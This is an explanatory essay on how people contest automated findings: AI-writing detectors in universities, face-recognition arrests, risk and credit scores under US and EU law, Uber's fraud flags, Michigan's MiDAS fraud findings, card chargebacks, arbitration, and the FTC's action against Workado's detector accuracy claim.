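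The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) published six case summaries alongside the note, on 15 July 2025 according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. In the first, described in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, an autistic student received a mark of zero after a panel compared the disputed essay with the student's earlier work. The panel had considered more than the detector's result, as the OIA wants, but it had not shown the student all the evidence it relied on or properly considered the student's plans and notes. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university reconsidered the case and cleared the student.

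In another case, Turnitin's score led to a viva, an oral examination about the work. The university decided that the student didn't understand the coursework well enough to have written it. The OIA upheld this complaint too. The university had shared none of its evidence before the viva and hadn't asked how the student worked on the assignment. The student said too much time had passed to remember the details, which is a reason to treat a late viva with caution.

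A third university reported that a student had admitted to using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA read the transcript and found that the student had admitted only to looking up synonyms on Google. It partly upheld the complaint, noting that the university had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Aformeziem's commentary on these cases, *Catching the wrong students* (2026), points to substantial research showing that it is. Newer results are more mixed, but a university that relies on a score should know which studies cover its own tool.

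Fabricated references are stronger evidence, because a plain writing style doesn't cause them. In one case that the OIA helped settle, a university relied heavily on them. But the student had produced earlier drafts and the sources that the references should have cited, and the university hadn't explained why these were unpersuasive. The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted in a viva to using AI without declaring it. It also rejected one from an MBA student who used a detector to argue that a marker's feedback was partly AI-generated.

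The ombudsman (OIA) mostly reviews how a university reached its decision, so these outcomes can't show how often detectors are wrong. It reported in *System under strain highlighted* that AI had not been an area of rapid growth in its 2025 casework.

### Why Washington State dropped its detector

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo to instructors, gives several reasons. Between 2023 and 2025, the hearing board found the student "not responsible" in 33% of its cases about AI use because the accuser's only evidence was a detector's result. Only instructors could see the reports, so students couldn't raise a problem before an accusation. Students were also increasingly distressed and angry about false flags.

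The 33% figure means that in a third of its AI cases, the university put a student through a hearing on evidence that its own board considered insufficient. Some of those students may have used AI, but the memo doesn't give a number.

Davis also estimated that Turnitin had wrongly flagged almost 1,485 pieces of work in autumn 2024, or 1% of the 148,547 it checked. That would be right only if people had written all of them. If students had used AI for 40% of the assignments, the same rate would give about 890 false flags, which is still a lot for one term.

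The university still doesn't let instructors bring a case on a detector's result alone. It doesn't accept suspicion alone either, and the memo cites research in which even people who regularly use AI wrongly labelled 4% or more of human texts as AI-written. Instructors need other evidence, such as a draft history or invented sources.

### Why a face match is only a lead

Police who search a face-recognition database have a similar problem. The software converts the face in a surveillance picture into a list of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every stored photograph, and returns the closest candidates. If the culprit isn't in the database, it may return someone who looks like the culprit.

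Suppose a database holds 10 million photographs and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. A search will produce about ten false matches. Even if the culprit is in the database and also matches, each of the 11 candidates has only about a 9% chance of being the right person before police consider other evidence. This is why many police departments call a match an investigative lead, meaning a reason to look into somebody but not enough to arrest them.

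Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face-matching software had linked a blurry surveillance image to an old driving licence photo of his. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not seen the theft and had only watched the video, so her identification added very little to the software's match, which was based on an image from the same footage.

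In June 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face-recognition result alone, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. Before holding a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

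Courts have been less consistent. In January 2025 a trial judge in Cleveland threw out evidence from a search in a murder case because police had not told the judge who issued the warrant that their identification came from Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. Prosecutors appealed. In Detroit, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face-recognition match and an identification by the victim. The judge in *Woodruff v. Oliver* called such searches potentially unreliable in August 2025 but still ruled for the detective. An arrest requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and an eyewitness identification is usually enough to meet it. The Detroit settlement therefore gives suspects more protection than the Constitution requires.

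A defendant can't test any of this without knowing that a search took place, so rulings on access to the details of a search, such as *State v. Arteaga*, matter here too.

### What counts as independent corroboration

A second piece of evidence is independent of a flag if whatever could have caused a false flag would not also have produced that evidence. A lineup after a face-recognition search often fails this test. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit out of a lineup 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. An identification is then six times more probable if the suspect is guilty, which raises the 9% from the earlier example to about 38%. But the software chose this suspect for looking like the culprit. If witnesses pick such a lookalike 40% of the time, the same identification raises the probability only to 13%. These rates are invented, but any innocent person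 whom software selects by resemblance faces this problem. Phone records that place the suspect near the shop, or stolen watches in the suspect's home, would be much better evidence.

A second detector may flag an essay for the same plain style that triggered the first. A professor's opinion adds less if the professor formed it after seeing a detector score of 100%. A file history is usually better evidence because it shows whether 2,000 words were pasted at once or added over nine evenings, whatever their style. A large paste doesn't prove cheating, though, since a student may have honestly written the text in another program.

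Combining several detection algorithms doesn't necessarily give a usable answer. A Canadian team is building a free tool to help courts identify AI-generated evidence, in which several leading algorithms vote on each item. The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026) reports that the team's co-director, Maura Grossman, has tried the tool in two real situations, and that both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful. One difficulty is that social media sites compress pictures and usually strip their metadata, and the original may be gone by the time a case reaches court.

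Two attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the disagreement was useful because any one of those algorithms alone might have given a court a misleadingly clear answer. Grossman told The Canadian Press that a person would still have to testify about the reasons for a conclusion. Lee explains that Canada's judicial guidance likewise directs judges to resolve a claim of fakery using the rest of the evidence.

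A strict corroboration rule can let cheating go unpunished. A student who disguises a chatbot's essay and checks the references may leave no other evidence, and at Washington State a detector's flag alone would not be enough to punish them. A university could reasonably require less evidence for an informal conversation with a student than for an expulsion. But although the finding against Newby led only to a workshop, it would still have counted against him if a detector had flagged another of his essays.

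## Scoring systems: credit, fraud, sentencing and work

A student accused of using a chatbot can produce early drafts, but someone with a bad risk score has no comparable evidence. A man rated as likely to commit another crime doesn't refute the score by never committing one, just as a renter with an 80% risk of a late return doesn't refute that estimate by returning on time. He can still argue that the data were wrong, that the score is irrelevant to the decision, or that the method is unsound. Each argument requires different information, and courts disagree about how much of it he should get.

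### The risk score at Eric Loomis's sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when ruling out probation.

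In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this use of the scores. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Loomis could check much of the data. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12).

Loomis also partly succeeded in his argument about relevance. A defence expert testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and the state's corrections department told its staff that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be. The court agreed with the department and added that a score can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision.

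Loomis could not examine the method, because Northpointe, the tool's maker, kept the weights secret. The secrecy also made the data harder to dispute. If he had proved that police had arrested him ten times rather than twelve, nobody in the courtroom could have said, without rerunning the tool, whether the two extra arrests had raised his score from medium to high.

The court required written warnings. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must state that the weights are secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have "raised questions" about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment. The court expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but a judge who reads them still doesn't know how big the possible racial disparity is. The trial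 judge said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the scores, so a warning seems unlikely to have changed the outcome.

Accuracy figures would have been more useful. The court cited a 2010 California study in which the general reoffending scale scored 0.70 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means the scale ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended above a randomly chosen person who didn't 70% of the time. The scale for violent crime scored below 0.70.

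A mathematical problem underlies the warning about minority offenders. An analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this, arguing that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates, for example if 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 200 of 1,000 in the other go on to reoffend.

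| | Higher-rate group | Lower-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of those, rated high risk | 300 | 120 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of those, rated high risk | 200 | 80 |
| Share of high ratings that are right | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The tool gives a high rating to 60% of reoffenders in each group, and its high ratings are equally accurate in both. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high rating in the first group as in the second. This difference comes entirely from the first group's higher rate of reoffending, and a judge cannot learn from a written warning which kind of fairness should count.

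In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, argued that nobody had shown that the prison service's psychological and risk tests worked for Indigenous people. Canada's Supreme Court held that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate, because it had known about the concern for years and had not researched it. Ewert didn't have to prove that his own scores were wrong, which he probably couldn't have done. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the lack of a local validation study led only to another warning, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

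### When a credit score is already a decision

Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), regulates how organisations use scores as well as how they explain them. Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract requires the decision, legislation with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

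A German woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said lenders made the actual decisions.

Under that answer, SCHUFA could refuse a full explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, closed this gap in the SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

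The legal status of a score depends on how much weight other people give it. A lender might say that it also considers income and savings. Counting how often it lends to people who score below its usual cut-off would test that claim. If it lends to only three such applicants in 1,000, the other factors hardly matter.

The ruling did not ban credit scoring or find anything wrong with OQ's score. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score had played a decisive role in the refusal, whether one of the exceptions applied, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for it.

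### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, later sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The agency said only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her.

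An expert appointed by the Vienna court said that CK would need the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value to check her score. To verify this information, she would also need a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. CK had a separate right to see the data so that she could correct mistakes.

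Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its trade secrets excused it from saying more, and Austrian law generally allowed such a refusal. The CJEU held that such a blanket rule conflicted with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

### Testing a score or only understanding it

An invented example shows how much the explanation in CK's case would cover. A phone company accepts applicants with at least 500 points. Everyone starts with 400, gains 60 for missing no payments in two years, and gains 15 for each year at the same address, up to five years. An applicant with no missed payments and two years at her address scores 490, so the company refuses her. It explains that one more year at the address would have raised her score to 505.

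If she has really lived there for four years, the explanation is very useful, because she can prove it with a tenancy agreement and raise her score to 520. She can also object that the length of a tenancy has little to do with paying a phone bill. But if the company has her address history right, she has no way to test whether people with short tenancies are more likely to default, or whether 15 points a year fairly measures the difference.

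Testing a credit score requires comparing past scores with whether borrowers repaid. A lender that refuses everyone below 500 never finds out how many of them would have paid. It could accept 200 applicants who scored just below 500 and see how many default. If the score implied a 12% default rate for this group, about 24 should default, and a result of six would be strong evidence that the score overstated the risk. An individual applicant can't run this experiment, but a regulator could ask for it.

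An explanation can also be false. CK discovered the problem with hers only because it so obviously contradicted the refusal. The expert's list of other people's scores was meant to expose less obvious falsehoods. If two people with the same relevant data had received different scores, the stated rule could not be the real one. Because the list contains other people's information, the CJEU's approach sends it to an authority or a judge first, and CK may then have to rely on them to test the explanation for her.

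A simpler scoring method makes this less necessary. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score with 12 criteria whose points consumers could look up and add together to check the total. They would still need outcome data to know whether the points make sense.

### Uber's fraud flags and the human reviewer

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two employees then examined the facts and decided.

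The court did not accept this for three of the drivers. The employees worked in Cracow and had not spoken to these drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown that the employees' work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its final decision on that conversation. The fourth driver had been interviewed before Uber closed the account, so the court accepted that a person had really been involved. An interview gives the driver a chance to offer an innocent explanation, though the fraud finding may still be wrong.

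The drivers in the three cases had also asked how the companies matched passengers, set fares and calculated fraud probability scores. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a commentary in a Dutch law journal, Metikoš explains that the court ordered the companies to disclose the factors in automated decisions and their relative weight at an aggregate level. The companies could limit what they disclosed to protect trade secrets, but could not withhold everything. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

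The court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, so the driver who got an interview lost the claim to an explanation. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020. Under the court's reading, a company could avoid explaining its scores by adding a brief human review.

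Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would fill part of this gap. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision that seriously affected them, even if a person made the decision. These systems include those used for credit scoring and managing workers, but not those used to detect financial fraud. Article 86 is due to apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus" amendments agreed in May 2026 left that date unchanged but postponed the main obligations for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Companies can therefore argue that a right that depends on the high-risk category has no effect until the rules for that category apply.

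The Dutch Data Protection Authority has since punished Uber far more severely than the Amsterdam court did. On 21 August 2026, it announced a fine of almost €825 million for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French privacy regulator CNIL, Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber will appeal.

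The Dutch regulator objected to the way Uber made these decisions, not to the accuracy of its fraud flags. Some of the suspended drivers may have been cheating. A new EU directive on platform work explicitly sets the same requirement, that a human must decide to suspend or close a worker's account. A worker who asks for a review must also get a written reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

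Drivers launched a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam on 2 September 2026, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of "gig workers"*. In the filing, which the Dutch courts publish as *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the drivers argue that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and assigns rides to drivers. If the claim succeeds, having a person review each decision would hardly be a practical remedy, because Uber makes these decisions far too often.

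### Houston's teacher ratings

Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS to rate teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with those of similar pupils. The program divided a teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and sorted teachers into bands. Suppose a teacher's pupils fell three points short of the expected gain and the lowest band began at −2. With a standard error of 1.4, the teacher would score −2.1 and land in the lowest band. With a standard error of 1.6, the teacher would score −1.9 and get a better rating. A teacher who couldn't see the calculation had no way to know which standard error was right.

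The district used low ratings as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. Its supplier, SAS, treated the code as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores from the material he was allowed to see. The district admitted it would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score on request. To do so, it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's ratings.

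In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He rejected their claim that the ratings were too irrational to use, because the Constitution allows imprecise methods. His answer to the trade-secret problem was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", which meant that the district couldn't end teachers' careers based on scores nobody could check, though SAS, whose software produced the scores, could keep its code secret.

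The district had already stopped using EVAAS when it settled the case in October 2017. In the settlement, it agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores could not be verified. The case therefore never went to trial on how many teachers EVAAS had rated wrongly.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. An error rate is available for MiDAS because it made findings about past conduct rather than predictions, and a review of the files could show whether a claimant had lied.

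One cause of false flags was that employers reported wages by quarter and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. If MiDAS spread her $6,500 over all 13 weeks, she would appear to have hidden earnings of $500 a week while claiming benefits.

The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could find fraud automatically. Claimants had to repay the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a $2,000 claim could become a $10,000 debt before interest. The state collected these debts by taking wages and tax refunds.

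The agency first reviewed 22,427 automatic fraud findings and found 93% of them wrong. A fuller review in 2017 covered cases both with and without human involvement.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These figures are the share of flags that were wrong, not false positive rates. Some of the people the review cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. But a finding that is wrong 85% of the time falls far short of any standard of proof. Human review is not a complete answer either. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but nearly half of the findings in the second row were wrong even with a person involved.

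Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in 2015 and repaid about $21 million. State law now forbids the unemployment agency to find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy, and an employee must examine the facts independently. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state for damages over violations of their right to due process. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million. By then, many claimants had already lost wages or gone bankrupt.

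### How Americans dispute a credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets Americans correct the data behind a credit score without going to court. Credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports. Bureaus aren't liable for every mistake, but consumers who sue over a wilful violation can recover $100 to $1,000 without proving a financial loss.

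A lender that refuses credit because of a credit report must say so, name the credit bureau and disclose the score it used, with the main factors that lowered it. The consumer can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any item. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Within five business days it must pass the dispute to whoever supplied the information, such as a bank, which must also investigate. The bureau has to correct or delete an item that is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. If the dispute fails, the consumer can add a short statement to the file.

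The rule about unverifiable items is the part of credit reporting law most useful for comparison with other automated findings. If a bank reports that a woman missed a payment in 2023 but has no record to support it, the credit bureau must remove the item, and she doesn't have to prove that she paid. Under the same rule, a rental company that had lost the photographs supporting a damage claim would have to withdraw the claim.

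A 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission suggests that the dispute procedure corrects many mistakes. Of 1,001 consumers who checked their reports with expert help, about 26% disputed an item that might affect their credit, and 21% got a bureau to change a report. The changes affected the scores of 13% of participants and moved about 5% into a better risk category. The participants had help that most consumers lack, so ordinary complaints may succeed less often.

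Credit bureaus receive so many disputes that they process most of them by computer. They commonly reduce a complaint to a short code and ask the bank whether its data are right. If the bank checks only the record that caused the complaint, it will confirm any mistake in it. In a January 2025 lawsuit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused Experian, one of the three big bureaus, of sham investigations of this kind.

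Matching a person to the wrong record can be as harmful as an error in the record itself. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car in his name because the credit bureau TransUnion had flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The Supreme Court let 1,853 people claim damages because TransUnion had sent their flags to other businesses, but not the 6,332 whose flags had stayed in its files.

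Under the Act, consumers can dispute a reported late payment but can't require a bureau to justify how many points it takes off their score. The Act may also come to cover hiring software. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software rates candidates for employers, arguing that its ratings are consumer reports under the Act. An employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a consumer report must first send them a copy. If the argument succeeds, candidates would have the chance to correct the data before being rejected, which neither Uber's drivers nor Michigan's claimants had.

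### Matching the remedy to the mistake

| Remedy | Example | What it can put right | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | *Loomis* | A judge's excessive trust in the score | The score and its secret weights |
| Explanation | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Wrong data, or a factor with no bearing on the decision | A method that predicts badly |
| Correction of inputs | Credit reports | False or unverifiable records | Unfair weights |
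| Human decision | Uber's drivers | A flag with an innocent explanation | Mistakes that the reviewer fails to question |
| Abandonment | Houston's ratings | Further decisions based on the score | Errors in whatever replaces it |

Warnings look like the weakest of these, because they leave the judge with the same number and no way to adjust it. Correcting records works well when a record is false, but it would have done little for someone whom MiDAS flagged because it averaged accurate wages. Fixing that error required a change to the method, and a claimant who saw only their own flag would have had difficulty discovering the problem. When thousands of people receive the same kind of score, a regulator can compare the scores with outcomes and find faults that none of those people could find alone.

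Abandoning a score also has drawbacks. The Wisconsin court pointed out that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or an official's habits. Those have no published weights or validation studies either, and they are harder to test because nobody records them as numbers. A school district that drops its ratings may go back to head teachers' opinions, which can be unfair in ways that leave no record. That is a good reason to keep a score that has performed well in a proper test, but Houston's teachers could not find out whether theirs had.

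## Decisions outside court: card issuers, arbitrators and regulators

A renter who can't persuade a rental company to drop a damage charge has options that cost less than a lawsuit. The bank that issued the credit card may reverse the charge, an arbitrator may decide whether the renter owes it, and a regulator may investigate the scanner used to justify it.

### A $440 charge on a credit card

In October 2025 Hertz billed a second customer in Atlanta $440 for a scuffed wheel, the same as it had billed Patrick in the summer, according to the car rental website AutoSlash (2025). The bill included $250 for the repair and $190 in fees, and the customer refused to pay. AutoSlash advises renters to photograph the car before and after the rental, and to use the pictures to dispute such charges with their card provider.

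In the United States, Regulation Z covers disputes over credit card bills. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives the rule with official comments. The renter must dispute the charge in a letter that reaches the card issuer within 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement showing it. The letter should give the amount and date and explain why the renter thinks the charge is wrong. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. In the meantime, the renter can withhold the $440, and the issuer can't try to collect it or report it as overdue.

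It is harder to show that a disputed scuff is a "billing error". The definition includes charges that the cardholder didn't authorise, but rental contracts commonly authorise charges for damage. The renter could reply that the contract authorises charges only for damage that happened during the rental, and state law would decide whether that is right. The definition also includes charges for goods or services that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, but that category doesn't fit because the renter got the car. The easiest category to use is a charge for which the cardholder requests clarification, including documentary evidence. A request for receipts alone isn't enough, so the letter should ask why the renter owes the money.

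An issuer must investigate reasonably before it rejects a claim. For unauthorised purchases, the CFPB comments suggest steps such as comparing signatures and checking where the goods went, but neither would show whether a scuff was new. The issuer can ask the renter for help, but can't automatically deny the claim because the renter refuses a particular request, such as providing an affidavit. If it rejects the claim, it must explain why and, on request, supply copies of documents showing the debt. The renter might then see what the rental company sent, but the rule doesn't require the company to send its pickup images.

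Another part of Regulation Z fits this dispute better because it lets cardholders raise the same defences against the issuer that they have against the merchant, including that they don't owe the money. But it generally applies only to purchases over $50 made in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home, and only while the balance is unpaid. Many people who rent cars at airports live outside that area.

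### What the rental company has to send

The issuer can pass the dispute to the rental company's bank under the card network's rules, a process known as a chargeback. The company then sends documents to defend the charge. Perseus Payments' *Defense Requirement*, a payment processor's checklist for disputed rental charges, requires proof that the customer agreed in writing to pay for damage, that the charge is no more than 15% above a damage estimate the customer accepted in writing, and that it isn't for loss of use.

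If the renter had accepted an estimate of $250, the company could defend at most $287.50 under this checklist, so the $190 in fees would take the bill well over the limit. The $497 for loss of use in the $4,567 Hertz bill that Elliott described would also fail. A renter who never accepted any estimate would have good grounds to dispute the whole charge. The checklist doesn't name the card network, and other networks may ask for different documents.

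The checklist also doesn't address who caused the damage. A scanner's report with photographs may be neither necessary nor sufficient to satisfy it, since a company with a signed estimate could pass with weak evidence about the scuff and could fail even with excellent photographs from both days if other items were missing. A careful issuer that looked beyond the checklist would still want both sets of photographs.

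Calling the charge fraud could backfire, because the rental company could win without anyone considering the scuff. For one type of Visa fraud dispute, the processor Valitor lists proof that the transaction took place during the same rental period as evidence a merchant can use, and the company could easily supply that. Another processor, Elavon, tells merchants in its guide to Visa disputes that they must prove the customer's claim invalid and that CCTV images don't count. That advice seems to concern fraud, where the question is who used the card, so it doesn't settle whether a bank would accept scanner images of a car.

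Visa also has a compliance procedure for rule breaches that its ordinary dispute process doesn't cover. Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules* gives the example of a merchant that adds a delayed charge without first getting the customer's consent.

Once its time limit has passed, the issuer can't reverse a credit it gave for the error, even if the rental company later finds a conclusive photograph. An issuer that doesn't follow the procedure also generally has to credit the disputed amount. But the issuer decides only what happens on the card account, and as Couch-Friedman warned, the rental company can still send the debt to collectors. A renter who loses the dispute can't make the issuer investigate substantially the same complaint again.

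### A private hearing with little appeal

If the rental contract has an arbitration clause, the renter may have to use an arbitrator or a small-claims court instead of an ordinary court. Some clauses exclude property damage claims, so whether the restriction applies depends on the wording.

The relaxed rules of evidence that let an arbitrator read the scanner's report also let the renter submit phone photos, a published study of the scanner or news reports about other false bills. If the arbitrator decides on documents alone, nobody can ask the employee who approved the bill which pictures they looked at.

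Arbitration also limits how much the renter can find out. In a lawsuit, the renter's lawyer could demand a month of scan results from a branch and question the scanner's supplier under oath. An arbitrator might order the company to produce the pickup images, but would probably consider a month of scans too much for a $440 dispute. The renter could therefore show that the scanner was wrong about one wheel, but would have trouble showing that it often makes the same mistake.

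Mistakes in an arbitrator's award are hard to correct. Suppose an arbitrator takes a 1% false positive rate to mean that the company is 99% likely to be right. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, courts can set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, bias or refusal to hear important evidence, but not for an ordinary mistake of fact or law like this one. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the parties can't expand those grounds by contract. A renter would have a better chance of getting the award set aside if the arbitrator had refused to look at the pickup images than if the arbitrator had looked at them and misunderstood the statistics.

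Most awards are also private. California requires companies that run consumer arbitrations to publish data about their cases, including the business involved, the type of dispute and the result, but not the arbitrator's reasoning. The data can show that a rental company usually wins, but not whether it wins because its photographs are good or because its customers have no evidence. The company can learn from every award in its own cases, but the next renter usually cannot see them.

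### Automated findings about workers

Labour arbitration is somewhat more open, because publishers collect some of the awards and unions keep their own. In American workplaces with a union contract, an employer that dismisses someone usually has to prove just cause. Arbitrators often want stronger proof when the employer alleges dishonesty, because a dismissal for dishonesty can make it hard for the worker to find another job.

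How well an arbitrator can check an automated finding depends on what data the system kept. If an AI camera in a lorry flags the driver for using a phone, the arbitrator can watch the clip and may see that the driver was holding a sandwich. A telematics system that counts sudden braking from a vehicle's sensors is harder to check, because the count doesn't show whether the driver braked to avoid a child in the road.

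Some unions have bargained for a rule about this in advance. Under the national contract between UPS and the Teamsters union, UPS can't discharge a driver solely because of data from GPS or a successor system, and must confirm the violation by direct observation or other evidence. The rule has an exception for dishonesty, meaning an intent to defraud the company. This exception is odd, because location data can show that a truck stopped for 40 minutes but is little evidence of what the driver intended.

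An older dispute over a paper test shows how hard it can be to contest a score in arbitration. Detroit Edison, a power company, turned down employees for a job because they scored too low on aptitude tests, and their union took the case to arbitration. The company shared its validation studies but not the test questions. The arbitrator found the tests reliable and upheld the decision, though he thought the lack of access had hampered the union. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the company did not have to give the union the test papers and could require workers' consent before releasing their scores. The union could use the validation studies to examine how well the tests predicted job performance overall, but without the questions it was much harder to argue that a particular item was unfair or irrelevant to the job.

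### Workado's 98% claim

A regulator usually examines whether a company had good evidence for what it said about its product. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC can act against a company for an accuracy claim it couldn't support at the time. It therefore doesn't have to measure the product's true error rate or prove that a mistake harmed any particular customer.

Workado, an Arizona company, advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or a chatbot had written a text. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint*, issued in August 2025, the company had not built or tested the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts written by people or by ChatGPT, and put it online for anyone to use. Workado sold it mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing,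 and said it also worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. On a mix of non-academic human and AI writing, their best result was 74.5%. The model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written text, which led an FTC official to say it "did no better than a coin toss" when the agency announced the proposed settlement.

That comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector will catch some AI-written copy, but it could mislead someone accused of using AI because of a detector's result. The 53.2% is the detector's sensitivity, and the complaint doesn't give a false positive rate. If both figures came from one test in which half the texts were human, the detector must have wrongly flagged 4.2% of the human texts. It would then be nearly 13 times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one. In a class where a fifth of essays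 are AI-written, about 76% of its flags would be right. That is better than a coin toss, but far below 98% and much too weak to justify expelling anyone.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Decision and Order*, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep the test data, the testing protocols and any statistical analysis behind such claims, along with its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected uses. It must also document how it kept training data out of the tests. For five years after it last makes a claim, it must keep any evidence that contradicts the claim, including customer complaints.

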